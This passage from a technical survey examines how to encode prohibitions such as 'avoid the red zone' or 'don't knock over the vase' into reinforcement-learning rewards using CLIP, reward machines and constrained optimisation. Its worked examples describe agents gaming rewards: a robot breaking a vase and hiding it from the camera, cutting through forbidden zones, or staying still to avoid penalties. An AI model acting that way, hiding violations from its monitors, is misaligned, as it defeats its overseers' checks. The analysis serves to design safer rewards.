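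The quickest way to remove the vase from the picture may be to sweep it off the table. Suppose the cup is in place, 60 frames remain, and the fallen vase stays visible for five frames before it rolls out of view. Compared with leaving the vase alone, the robot loses about 1.1 in total reward over those five frames and gains about 22 over the remaining 55. So the robot can still learn from this reward to break the vase, even though the reward scores a visible fallen vase correctly. The negated prompt didn't have this fault, because it gave the robot no reason to hide the vase.

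### Removing the incentive to hide

One remedy is to compare the fallen vase with an upright one, so that the part the two descriptions share cancels out:

R = a · cos(cup) + b · [cos(upright vase) − cos(fallen vase)]

Here each cosine compares the frame with the named prompt, and a and b are weights. As in the more realistic version of the calculation, suppose an upright vase has its own feature u, which k replaces when the vase falls. The two vase prompts are then (v + u)/√2 and (v + k)/√2. With the cup in place, the difference in brackets is 0.41 for an upright vase, −0.41 for a fallen one and 0 for a vase out of view.

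| Frame, with the cup placed | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | a = 0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vase upright | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Vase knocked over | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Vase out of view | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, hiding the vase still scores highest by a small margin, because frames showing only the cup score higher on the cup prompt. Doubling b makes the upright vase the best outcome. But a larger b also gives the robot more reason to hide a vase that has already fallen, since hiding it raises the score from −0.12 to 0.50. The section on whole-episode constraints discusses how to choose a penalty's weight.

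The baseline formula that Rocamonde and colleagues used for the humanoid can make the same comparison. A designer could use "a vase lying on its side" as the baseline, instead of a neutral description, and "a vase standing upright" as the goal. The frame's position along the line between the two prompts then rises and falls with the difference between its similarities to them.

A second remedy is to describe the whole permitted scene, without subtracting anything. The prompt "a cup and an upright vase on a table" has the vector (g + v + u)/√3. The score is 1.00 when the cup is in place and the vase is upright, 0.67 when the vase has fallen and 0.58 when it is out of view. Hiding the vase now lowers the score whether or not it has fallen. For this task, turning the prohibition into a goal works better in the toy calculation.

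This works only if the permitted states look alike. A vase that hasn't fallen looks much the same in every frame, but a car that hasn't collided could be almost anywhere on the road. That variety was the original argument for negative goals. The approach also requires CLIP to apply "upright" to the vase rather than the cup and to detect a difference in pose, and CLIP does neither reliably.

A designer can also change the camera. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang and colleagues use an overhead view partly because nearby objects can't block it as they can block a view from the car. The simulator draws the view around the car, so the car can't point it away from a collision. For the vase, a ceiling camera that covers both the floor and the table would leave fewer places to hide the pieces. The designer could also add a fixed penalty whenever a separate object detector fails to find the vase, though this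 could punish the robot for the detector's mistakes.

### Risk descriptions written by a generative model

A fixed negative goal can't cover every danger on the road, so two later driving methods use a generative model to describe the current risk and then subtract the frame's similarity to that description.

*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fixed pair of prompts, "the car is about to crash" for the state to avoid and "no collisions occur" for the ideal. The ideal has the same problem as VLM-RL's positive goal, and here the negated phrase is the whole prompt. If CLIP ignores "no", both prompts are about crashes, and subtracting one from the other leaves little signal. When the overhead view differs enough from recent ones, a small generative model with 256 million parameters writes a new pair, with one sentence for the present hazard and one for the ideal outcome.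 That pair stays in use until the scene changes again.

As a result, the same frame can earn different rewards depending on which prompts are in use at the time. A good description of the hazard also matches the frame closely, which increases the penalty even if the car did not cause the hazard and is responding well.

DriveMind's success rate in CARLA was 0.97, compared with 0.93 for VLM-RL. Over ten routes and three training runs, that is a difference of about one trip. The average scores for all the competing methods are identical to those Huang and colleagues published in their VLM-RL paper, which suggests that Wasif and colleagues copied them instead of rerunning the methods.

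The researchers also removed one part of the reward at a time, which gives better evidence of what the language contributes. Without the subtraction of prompts, the success rate fell to 0.67 and the average collision speed rose from 0.01 to 1.66 km/h. This is close to the control that VLM-RL lacked, although another term in the reward still used the ideal prompt. Without the factors for speed, lane position, heading and stability, the car averaged 0.58 km/h and never succeeded, so the prompts made a moving car safer but didn't get it to drive.

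Wasif and colleagues also scored 10,000 overhead views derived from real dashcam images. The reward was positive for 77.4% of them, compared with 88.0% in the simulator. The similar distributions suggest the scores don't collapse on real roads, but the researchers didn't check whether the dangerous scenes got the low scores.

DriveVLM-RL keeps VLM-RL's fixed prompts for the overhead view and adds a second score from the front camera. When a detector finds a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or one of eight kinds of animal, the generative model Qwen3-VL describes the risk, for example "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". Its instructions include ten standard descriptions that it can reuse or adapt. CLIP then scores the camera image against "the road is clear with no car accidents" and this description. DriveVLM-RL adds the difference between these two scores to the overhead score, and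 the sum sets the target speed, much as in VLM-RL.

Huang and colleagues retrained the earlier methods in traffic that included pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. These are averages from the end of training:

| Method | Episodes with a collision | Routes completed per episode | Distance per episode | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORD | 6% | 0.72 | 111 m | 60.9 |
| VLM-RL | 41% | 2.77 | 807 m | 1.50 |
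| DriveVLM-RL | 19% | 3.97 | 1,347 m | 1.61 |

DriveVLM-RL collided in less than half as many episodes as VLM-RL and drove further, but the two methods collided about equally often per kilometre. The clearest gain was in severity, with an average collision speed of 1.75 km/h in the test, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest earlier method based on a vision-language model.

LORD again covered little ground, only 111 metres on average, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it avoided collisions by suppressing movement. That conclusion is less certain here than in the first CARLA study. At LORD's average speed of 15.8 km/h, 111 metres takes about 25 seconds, while the simulator ends an episode for a stuck car only after 90 seconds. Some of the cars may have left their lane, which also ends an episode. The three training runs differed widely, so the averages can't settle whether the conclusion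 is right.

Huang and colleagues also removed the explicit collision penalty and report that the collision rate stayed low "through semantic risk reasoning alone". That claim is too strong if a collision still ended the episode, as it did in the main experiment. The remaining rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a car that crashed would still lose any reward it could have earned later.

The front-camera score also depends on what the camera can see. If the detector finds nobody, the score is 0. If a visible pedestrian makes the score negative, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van leads to a higher target speed than a visible one, although a careful driver would also slow down for the van.

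## Making "never" hold over a whole episode

Even if a detector caught every visible violation, a policy could still be rewarded overall for breaking the rule. "Avoid the red zone" forbids entry at every step, but training maximises a sum of rewards, so a gain in one frame can make up for a penalty in another. Suppose for now that the penalty score is 0.05 in every frame that shows a violation and 0 in every other frame. The designer multiplies this score by a weight w and subtracts the result from the reward for the goal.

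### What a shortcut is worth

Let the wheeled robot's episode have a fixed length, and let each step at the goal earn 0.05. Driving straight through the red zone puts the robot inside it for three frames but gets it to the goal ten steps sooner than the detour. Without discounting, the two sides of the trade are

gain from crossing = 10 × 0.05 = 0.50

cost of crossing = 3 × 0.05 × w = 0.15w

Crossing therefore gives the robot more total reward unless w is above 3.3. With w = 1, the robot learns to cross even though the detector is right in every frame.

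That threshold holds only for this shortcut. Here a step at the goal and a frame inside the zone count equally before weighting, so the break-even weight is the number of steps saved per frame inside. If the robot can save four steps by crossing a corner of the zone for one frame, w has to exceed 4. Discounting also changes the threshold. With γ = 0.95, a robot that enters at step 5 and arrives at step 10 instead of step 20 breaks even at about 2.2, because the penalty comes before the reward and is discounted less.

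Deterring risky shortcuts takes a larger weight w. Suppose a route runs along the edge of the zone and the robot slips in for three frames with probability q. The route raises expected reward when 0.50 is more than q × 0.15w, so with w = 10 the robot accepts any chance of a violation below one in three. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend checking any reward function by finding the risk at which the risky and safe options have equal expected reward, then comparing it with the risk that people would accept. They applied eight checks, including this one, to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, and most of the reward functions failed this one.

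The weight needed for the vase depends on what happens after it falls. Suppose a careless swing of the arm knocks the vase over but places the cup ten steps sooner, which is again worth 0.50.

| The fallen vase | Frames in view | Weight needed to deter the swing |
|---|---|---|
| Stays where it fell | 60 | above 0.17 |
| Rolls out of view | 2 | above 5 |
| Drops out of view at once | 0 | no weight is enough |

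A vase that falls in the last two frames of the episode costs as little as one that rolls away after two.

### What a reward on the current state cannot express

A designer might want every episode with a violation to rank below every clean one, and all episodes with a violation to rank equally, since "never" is all or nothing. No reward on the current frame can produce this ranking, even for episodes of two frames. Let r_out and r_in be the rewards outside and inside the zone. The episodes in–in and out–in have to tie, so

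r_in + r_in = r_out + r_in

and hence r_in = r_out. But then the clean episode, out–out, ties with them too.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks can be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of whole episodes like the one above. For each definition, they proved that some tasks have no such reward. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position.

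Another of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. Any reward that makes both policies optimal also makes both actions optimal in each state, so using the same action in both states is optimal too. An action's value depends on the state and on what follows, and the reward cannot depend on which action the agent chose in the other state.

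Such tasks aren't rare. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, nearly every setting they tried produced some sets that no reward could express. The share of expressible sets fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

A reward can still express a prohibition on its own. If the acceptable policies are exactly those that never enter the zone, a reward of −1 inside and 0 outside works, because every acceptable policy returns 0 and every other policy returns less. Adding a goal brings back the trade-off, and the usual rewards may then fail to produce the behavior the designer wanted. In one experiment, Abel and colleagues used a grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable policies were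 extremely cautious next to the fire. The agent learned slightly different policies from an ordinary reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, but it learned an acceptable one from a reward generated by the researchers' algorithm.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these limits apply to rewards that use the same state space as the environment. A designer can get around them by adding information to the state. On the grid, recording the previous direction would let the reward penalise every turn.

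### Adding a violation flag

Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, expresses "never p" as "always not p", or G ¬p. Here p is true whenever the robot is in the red zone. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes a standard way to turn such formulas into rewards. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a machine with a few internal states that processes the episode one step at a time. The agent's state includes the automaton's state.

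For "always not p", two internal states are enough. The automaton starts in "clean", moves to "violated" the first time p is true, and stays there. The same rule as a flag b is

b₀ = 0, b_(t+1) = max(b_t, p_t)

The reward can now depend on the flag as well as the environment's state. If the agent loses a fixed amount P when the flag changes from 0 to 1, the two-frame episodes in–in, in–out and out–in all return −P and out–out returns 0, a ranking that was impossible without the flag.

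*Reward Machines* (2020) shows that a machine with one internal state can represent any reward that depends only on the current state, and that more internal states let the reward depend on patterns in the agent's history. A prohibition on one event needs very few internal states, but a finite machine cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how often the agent has visited a place.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for serving food only if the server has washed their hands and not dirtied them since. An agent that ignores the past will behave badly in such a task. The paper's algorithms learn from recorded episodes what the agent needs to remember. A written prohibition makes this step unnecessary because the designer already knows what to remember.

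In the red-zone example, a one-off penalty P above 0.50 deters the crossing whether it takes three frames or nine. In the vase example, the robot gains nothing by clearing away the pieces once a frame has shown the fall. Alternatively, the designer could give the goal reward only while the flag is 0. The crossing then forfeits the whole goal reward, and the designer doesn't have to choose a weight.

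Both designs stop discouraging violations after the first one. A robot that has already entered the zone gets no further penalty for staying there or returning, and if it has forfeited the goal reward, it also has no incentive to finish the task. That may be acceptable for a vase, which can only break once, but it would be a poor rule for a zone where people are working. There, the designer could also keep a per-frame penalty.

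The agent also needs the flag as an input, because otherwise it gets different rewards in situations that look the same to it. The flag can only store the detector's output, so it won't record a vase that falls out of every camera's view.

### Ending the episode at a violation

A simpler kind of memory is to stop the episode when a violation occurs. No later frame can then earn a reward. This deters the robot only if it has something to lose. Let V be the return it could still earn by obeying, and let C be a penalty at the moment of termination. Violating gives −C and obeying gives V, so the rule works when

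V > −C

With C = 0, V has to be positive. It was negative in the earlier example with shifted scores, where the robot drove into the red zone to stop accumulating negative scores. *ROSARL* (2023) gives a similar example, in which the optimal policy is to go straight to the unsafe state when the penalty for reaching it is only 1. The agent takes the safe route only once the penalty exceeds 2.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) avoids this by treating an unsafe state as one the agent can't leave, with a reward of −C at every later step. In the simplest case, a bad action leads to the unsafe state at the next step. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, obeying is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ) and violating at most r_max − γC/(1 − γ). Obeying is therefore better whenever

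C > [(1 − γ) r_max − r_min] / γ

With rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and γ = 0.95, any C above about 0.055 is enough. The episode can still stop at the violation, as long as the program subtracts a final penalty of C/(1 − γ), which is the discounted sum of C over all the steps that would have followed. Here that penalty is about 1.1.

### Why some finite penalty is always enough

In a finite problem, a large enough penalty weight w prevents all violations if at least one policy never violates the prohibition. Let J(π) be policy π's expected task return, and N(π) its expected total penalty score before weighting. The agent maximises J(π) − wN(π).

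1. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies. Let δ be the smallest value of N among those that sometimes violate the prohibition. Then δ is greater than 0.
2. Let J_max and J_min be the highest and lowest task returns of any policy, and choose w > (J_max − J_min)/δ.
3. A deterministic policy that sometimes violates the prohibition then scores at most J_max − wδ, which is less than J_min.
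4. A violation-free policy pays no penalty and scores at least J_min, so it is better.
5. The score of a randomised policy is an average of the scores of deterministic ones, so a randomised policy that sometimes violates the prohibition can't be optimal either.

The penalty is 0 for every violation-free policy, so it doesn't affect which of them is best at the task. In theory, a weight far above the threshold does no harm.

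The proof's threshold is high because it has to cover every possible shortcut. In a 100-step episode, the robot can earn at most 100 × 0.05 = 5 from the goal. If nothing in the environment is random, the smallest possible violation adds 0.05 to N, so the threshold is w = 100, compared with 3.3 for the shortcut in the example. Randomness raises the threshold further because δ can be tiny. If a route saves ten steps but has a 1% chance of putting the robot in the zone for one frame, only a weight above 1,000 deters it.

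*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this result for environments without randomness, including those with continuous states. It also shows that the required penalty depends on how long failure can be unavoidable before it happens. If T is the longest such delay, the penalty threshold contains a factor of 1/γ^T, which grows with longer delays and with heavier discounting of the future. With γ = 0.95, this factor is 2.8 for a delay of 20 steps and about 170 for a delay of 100.

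If every policy carries some risk, for instance when the floor is slippery everywhere, no penalty can eliminate violations. *ROSARL* therefore defines a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and looks for the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe.

### How a large weight magnifies false alarms

A designer who doesn't know the threshold might choose a huge weight. This would work with a perfect detector, but the weight also multiplies the detector's mistakes.

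Suppose the goal is next to the red zone. When the robot stands at the goal, the detector wrongly reports it as inside in a fraction f of frames. It makes no mistakes elsewhere. The average value of a frame at the goal is then

0.05 − w × f × 0.05 = 0.05(1 − wf)

Once wf exceeds 1, reaching the goal earns less reward than parking far from the zone, so the robot's best policy is to do nothing, like LORD's stationary car. This happens at a false-alarm rate of 5% if w is above 20, or 1% if w is just above 100, as the proof requires.

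The detector's errors are harmful when they depend on what the robot does. A robot that works near the forbidden thing gives the detector many more chances to be wrong than one that stays where it started. Errors that affect every frame equally don't matter here, because the episode has a fixed length.

Purely random noise leaves the best policy unchanged but makes it harder to find. If each frame's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the error in the total over 100 frames has a standard deviation of 0.1. With w = 10, that standard deviation rises to 1.0, twice the 0.50 at stake in the crossing.

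The flag is even more sensitive to false alarms, since a single one marks the rest of the episode as violated. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame, about 63% of clean 100-step episodes would end with the flag set (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Requiring three detections in a row would reduce this to about one clean episode in 10,000 if errors were independent, but CLIP's errors on neighbouring frames are likely to be related. The robot could also cross a zone without setting the flag if it cleared the zone in two frames.

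*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses a different kind of noise, which is in the rewards themselves. It extends ordinary reward machines, which output fixed numbers, to handle rewards that vary at random. A false alarm, by contrast, is an error about whether p happened, and it sends the machine into the wrong internal state.

### Letting training set the weight

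A constrained Markov decision process keeps the violations out of the reward. They go into a separate signal, the cost, and the designer sets a limit d on its expected total:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return and J_C the expected total cost. A common method of solving the problem combines the two in a Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 plays the part of the penalty weight. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating the multiplier:

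λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. If the cost is over the limit, λ rises. If the cost is under the limit, λ falls and the task reward counts for more.

In the red-zone example, if each frame inside the zone has a cost of 1, crossing earns 0.50 in reward and incurs three units of cost, so the detour becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 0.167. With d = 0, η = 0.01 and λ starting at 0, a robot that finds the best policy in every round of training crosses in each of the first six rounds. Each crossing raises λ by 0.03, so λ reaches 0.18 after the sixth round and the robot takes the detour from then on, without the designer having to know the break-even weight.

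Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show how much work this can save. Their agent, in a task modelled on video games, had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven weights for each constraint. With only the marker constraint, the agent met it at every weight. When they added the lava constraint, 2 of the 49 combinations gave an agent that met both constraints and did the task well. With all three constraints, none of the 343 combinations did.

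Theory also supports keeping several signals separate. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* showed that one reward can't express every set of acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can if the policies are deterministic, but it gives no algorithm for checking whether a particular number of rewards is enough for a given task.

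### Limits above zero

"Never" corresponds to d = 0. Any higher limit allows some violations, because J_C is an average over episodes. Roy and colleagues recommend costs of 0 or 1, so that the limit reads as a rate, such as "in the lava in at most 1% of steps". But 1% of a 100-step episode is one frame on average, so the wheeled robot could spend three frames crossing the zone in one episode out of three and stay within the limit.

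With a limit above zero, training can also alternate between two policies instead of settling on one. In the same example, d = 0.3 allows a three-frame crossing in one episode out of ten. Once λ passes 0.167, the robot takes the detour. That keeps it below the limit, so λ falls until crossing scores higher again. Eventually the robot crosses in one training round out of ten. The average over the rounds is exactly 0.3, but within each round the robot either always crosses or never does, so the final policy depends on when training stops.

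The best policy for d = 0.3 would cross at random in 10% of episodes, but no fixed penalty makes it the only optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues show the same problem in a one-state example where the best permitted policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. At the critical penalty, the risky and safe actions are equally good, so always taking the risk and never taking it are both optimal. But if the limit is zero, any penalty above the threshold works.

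If the agent can't meet a limit, λ keeps growing and the task reward stops mattering. Roy and colleagues rescale the multipliers so that they and the task weight add up to 1. They also propose making task success one of the constraints, which discourages the agent from satisfying the others by standing still.

### Why a cosine is a poor cost

A cost of 0 or 1 requires a decision about each frame. Using the similarity to a negative goal as the cost avoids that decision but makes it hard to set a limit for the whole episode. Suppose the prompt is "a robot in the red zone", and its cosine similarity is 0.25 with every permitted frame and 0.30 with every frame inside the zone. Over 100 steps, the total cost is 25.00 for a clean episode and 25.15 for an episode with three frames in the zone. A limit of zero is impossible to meet, and a useful limit has to fall in the narrow gap between these totals.

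Suppose the designer sets d = 25.1, and a lighting change then raises every cosine by 0.01. A clean episode now totals 26.00, so λ rises without limit even though the robot obeys. If the change instead lowers every cosine by 0.01, an episode with a crossing totals 24.15, so λ falls to 0 and the robot crosses without penalty. A constant shift was harmless when the cosine was part of a reward in a fixed-length episode, but here it determines whether the constraint has any effect.

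The sum also lets the robot compensate for violations. If the cosine is 0.01 lower in one corner of the room, 15 frames there cancel the extra penalty from a crossing.

The difficulty appears in practice in two papers by the same researchers. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, trained a simulated race car with a limit of 25 on its collision cost. CLIP compared each frame with danger prompts such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The average danger score, c̄, entered the multiplier's update alongside the real cost:

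λ ← λ + η₁(J_C − d) + η₂(c̄ − τ)

The idea was that the score would rise before a collision and tighten the constraint early. The June preprint reported that this happened.

Their September paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), found no evidence for it. On the hardest track, CLIP scores averaged lower in the 1 to 40 steps before contact than in other frames without contact. The danger score, rescaled from the cosine as (cos + 1)/2, averaged 0.624, while the reference level τ was 0.5. These correspond to cosines of about 0.25 and 0. The average score was well above the reference level, even though 0.5 looks like a natural midpoint, so the extra term was close to a constant.

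The term was also tiny. With η₂ = 0.01, it came to about 0.001, while the gap between the real cost and its limit was typically around 15. When the researchers recalculated the updates without the term, λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run. A larger η₂ wouldn't have provided a warning either. With η₂ = 100, a constant score of 0.624 would only lower the effective limit from 25 to about 12.6. Averaging over a whole round of training also discards the order of events, as Tetteh and Fleming point out, so it would have lost the timing from even a perfect detector.

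The September paper also shows that a low cost may only mean that a car didn't drive far. None of the trained cars completed the first of the track's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes, and across six groups of agents the cost rose almost linearly with the distance driven (a correlation of 0.98). Most of the return reported in June was a bonus from CLIP for resembling prompts about good driving. One group had a return of 31.8 with the bonus and 0.06 without it.

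In another simulator, the full method reduced the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost from 31.6% to 19.4% in the densest traffic, but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% in the lightest. Since the multiplier term had almost no effect, the CLIP bonus in the reward is more likely to have caused both changes. Part of the improvement in dense traffic may again come from inactivity, since 28.6% of episodes with the bonus had no cost and hardly any return, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary constrained method.

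## Separate costs and yes-or-no questions

Cosine similarity makes a poor cost because no particular value marks a violation. A designer can instead train a separate model to turn a written prohibition into a cost, or ask a generative vision-language model a question such as "Is the vase lying on its side?" Either way, the goal prompt only has to describe the goal, such as "a cup on the table", and the cost goes into a constrained decision process.

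### Turning a constraint into a map

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, built a set of tasks called HazardWorld to test agents on written prohibitions. In the grid version, an agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a 13 × 13 map that also contains lava, water and grass. It sees only the 7 × 7 cells around it. In the robot version, a simulated robot drives to a goal among vases, pillars and moving cubes. Crowdworkers wrote 984 constraint texts for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. The texts are of three types:

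- **Budgetary** constraints limit how often the agent may enter something, such as lava at most five times.
- **Relational** constraints set a minimum distance, such as more than two steps from water.
- **Sequential** constraints apply only after some other event, such as a ban on water once the agent has walked on grass.

"Avoid the red zone" is a budgetary constraint with a budget of zero.

A network called the constraint interpreter takes the text and the agent's current view and predicts a mask, with 1 for each visible cell the text forbids and 0 for the rest. It also predicts the budget. For sequential constraints, it keeps a memory of the cells the agent has visited. The policy receives the mask and a running count of violations beyond the budget.

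The interpreter needs detailed supervision. A random policy first explores the maps, and the simulator supplies the correct mask and budget for each text. The agent's policy trains only after this, using the interpreter's predicted costs. Yang and colleagues found that training the interpreter and policy at the same time risked fitting the policy to wrong masks.

Yang and colleagues tested the agents on new maps with a changed reward (the key was now worth −3 points), new constraint texts and no cost signal. The baselines included a network that received the text and the view together, without a mask. The agents with an interpreter earned up to 11 times as much reward as the baselines and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8, but Yang and colleagues consider the benchmark far from solved. The new texts expressed the same underlying constraints as the training texts, so the test covers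 new wordings more than new prohibitions.

A mask works well for the red zone because that prohibition concerns a place. It works less well for the vase, because a cost for entering the cell marked as the vase's location penalises touching the vase, whether or not it falls.

### When ignoring "not" does no harm

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, avoid the need for correct masks by comparing texts with each other:

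1. The language model GPT-3.5 condenses the constraint to what it prohibits.
2. A program uses templates to describe the agent's current situation in words.
3. A text encoder turns both texts into vectors.
4. If their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold (0.4 on the grid and 0.55 for the robot), the cost is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

A close match therefore counts as a violation. As with a negative goal, the reversal happens outside the text encoder, so the encoder can treat the prompt as a bag of words without causing an error. For example, "Do not step on lava" shares its content words with "the agent steps on lava", so the two match and the cost is correctly 1.

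The rule fails when a constraint describes the permitted behaviour. "Stay on the path" resembles a description of an obedient agent, so the agent would incur a cost for obeying. The condensing step can prevent this by replacing the instruction with a mention of the lava beside the path. On a map with a single safe path through lava, agents averaged 3.2 violations per episode with this step and 6.8 without it.

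Lou and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder on pairs of constraints, labelled by whether the two prohibit the same thing. It then caught 98.0% of violations, up from 86.6%, and 89.8% of the violations it flagged were real. In some tasks, the agents violated constraints less often than agents trained on the true cost. The researchers suggest that false alarms near hazards made the agents more cautious.

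This method needs no labelled violations, but somebody has to write the program that describes the scene. That is easy when a simulator reports what the agent is standing on. For the cup task, the program would have to detect whether the vase had fallen, which is what the designer wanted the model to do.

### Scoring a whole trajectory

A description of the current moment can't show whether the agent walked on grass earlier. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the constraint with the whole trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions so far. Each training example pairs a constraint with a trajectory that ends when it first violates that constraint. One network encodes the trajectory and a language model encodes the text. Training uses a contrastive loss like CLIP's, except that it allows several matches in a batch, because one trajectory can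 violate several constraints.

A second loss compares different moments of the same trajectory. Let p_t be the share of the similarity score that falls on step t, computed with the same exponential formula as CLIP's loss, and let T be the step of the violation. The loss is

L = −(1/T) [ Σ_{t<T} log(1 − p_t) + log p_T ]

It is small only when the similarity jumps at the violating step.

Image captions rarely provide such a comparison, so CLIP can ignore "no" with almost no increase in training loss. Here, the trajectory one step before the violation is a hard negative. Suppose the constraint forbids stepping on grass after touching lava, and the agent steps on grass, lava, bare floor and grass again. An encoder that registers only which surfaces the agent has visited gives the same score after steps 2, 3 and 4. If step 1 scores far lower, each of the other steps has p = 1/3, and the loss is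 about 0.48. An encoder that also registers the order can bring the loss close to zero, so training favors encoding the order.

The pairing also trains the encoder to recognize what each text forbids. A constraint to keep a distance of 0.2 from dangerous chemicals contains no negating word, but it is matched with trajectories that come closer than that. The encoder doesn't need a general rule for "not" because every text in the data is a constraint and every match is a violation.

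A further component assigns smaller costs to the steps before a violation. For a limit of eight contacts with lava, the cost was highest at the eighth, when one more would break the rule. Dong and colleagues compared these learned costs with the true cost, using three constrained learning algorithms. The figures are the average rates of violation:

| Algorithm | Grid, true cost | Grid, learned cost | Robot, true cost | Robot, learned cost |
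|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| FOCOPS | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The learned cost can't be better than the true cost at recognising violations. Its advantage is probably timing, since the true cost arrived only at the violation, when the episode ended. Without the learned costs for earlier steps, the violation rate rose in five of the six cases. A hand-written cost that also gave early warnings would be a fairer comparison.

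Early costs can also penalise permitted behaviour. In the lava and grass example, the agent is allowed to touch lava, but the learned cost was relatively high when it did, because touching lava made grass forbidden. If the designer wants the robot to use a permitted route, the cost works against the constraint as written.

In a separate detection test, the method caught 98% of violations, but about one alarm in five was false. The training pairs also came from a program that analysed random trajectories and filled in templates, so someone still had to define each violation in code. But the trained model can be reused, and it kept violations low without further training in a new environment with a wall of lava.

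### From simulator data to camera images

These three methods use grid cells, distance readings or other simulator data instead of camera images. The robot's coordinates would be enough for the red zone, but the data would have to include the vase's tilt to tell whether it had been knocked over. Because the simulator provides this information directly, the methods avoid the visibility problem that comes with any camera-based cost.

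*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) extends the approach to agents that produce text. It proposes turning written rules, such as "Do not reveal private data", into costs. *SafeDojo* (2026) extends the approach to a setting closer to a robot with a camera. It uses a video model to predict the results of the robot's actions, estimates the risk of collision from the model's internal representations, and trains the robot under a cost constraint. A prohibition on entering a red zone would presumably need a separate cost.

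Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, examined a safety score that does combine camera images with text. The score compares a frame's CLIP similarity to four captions about safe driving with its similarity to four about danger. They recorded simulated race cars that had trained without the score, so that it could not influence the driving.

The score fell before collisions by about 1.4 standard deviations when the nearest obstacle was far away, but by only 0.3 when it was close, too little to distinguish from zero. Negating the four safe captions hardly changed the result, and the scores with and without negation had a correlation of 0.95. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measured how closely a frame resembled the racetrack scene that the captions shared.

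Dong and colleagues' training method could in principle be applied to video by pairing clips with the constraints they violate. The clips would need to include near misses, such as a vase that wobbles but stays upright, so that the model couldn't succeed by recognising the scene alone.

### Asking a generative model

A generative vision-language model needs no such training before a designer can ask it about a violation. Tetteh and Fleming also scored their frames this way, asking Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model, whether the image showed what a caption described. The program doesn't wait for a written answer. It reads the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word, ℓ_yes and ℓ_no, and computes

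P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_no − ℓ_yes))

To turn this into a cost for the vase, the designer can ask "Is the vase lying on its side?" and set the cost to 1 when P(yes) is above 0.5. Unlike a cosine of 0.25, a probability of 0.5 has a fixed meaning, which is that the model gives both answers equal probability. It may still be the wrong threshold, because generative models can be biased towards "yes", as Alhamoud and colleagues point out.

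Alhamoud and colleagues also gave NegBench's multiple-choice questions on still images to LLaVA, a generative model. It did far better than the CLIP models, although its image encoder is a version of CLIP. This suggests that CLIP's errors on these questions come mainly from how it processes text. The researchers attribute LLaVA's better results to its language model, whose training text included many negations.

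The comparison doesn't completely isolate the text side. LLaVA received all four sentences at once and could compare them, while CLIP scored each one separately. LLaVA's language model also receives features from many patches of the image, while CLIP's similarity score uses a single vector for the whole image. Still, the result shows that CLIP's image features contain enough information to answer many questions that CLIP itself gets wrong.

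This may not hold for a vase that has only begun to tilt. Earlier research, which Tetteh and Fleming cite, found that CLIP can give nearly identical embeddings to visibly different images. If the encoder doesn't capture the tilt, the language model can't detect it, whatever question it is asked.

### Affirmative and negated questions

"Is the vase lying on its side?" contains no negation. The designer could also ask "Is the vase not lying on its side?" and reverse the answer, but results from *NegVQA* suggest this would be less reliable. Zhang and colleagues added negations to ordinary questions about images, such as who wrote a book, so that the right and wrong answers swapped. The best of the 20 models they tested, Qwen2-VL-72B, answered 92.2% of the original questions correctly and 72.7% of the negated ones. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 29.7 percentage points on average. People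 scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions.

A model that always ignored the negation would get nearly every negated question wrong if it knew the original answer. Suppose Qwen2-VL-72B ignored the negation in a share a of the questions and otherwise did as well as before. Then

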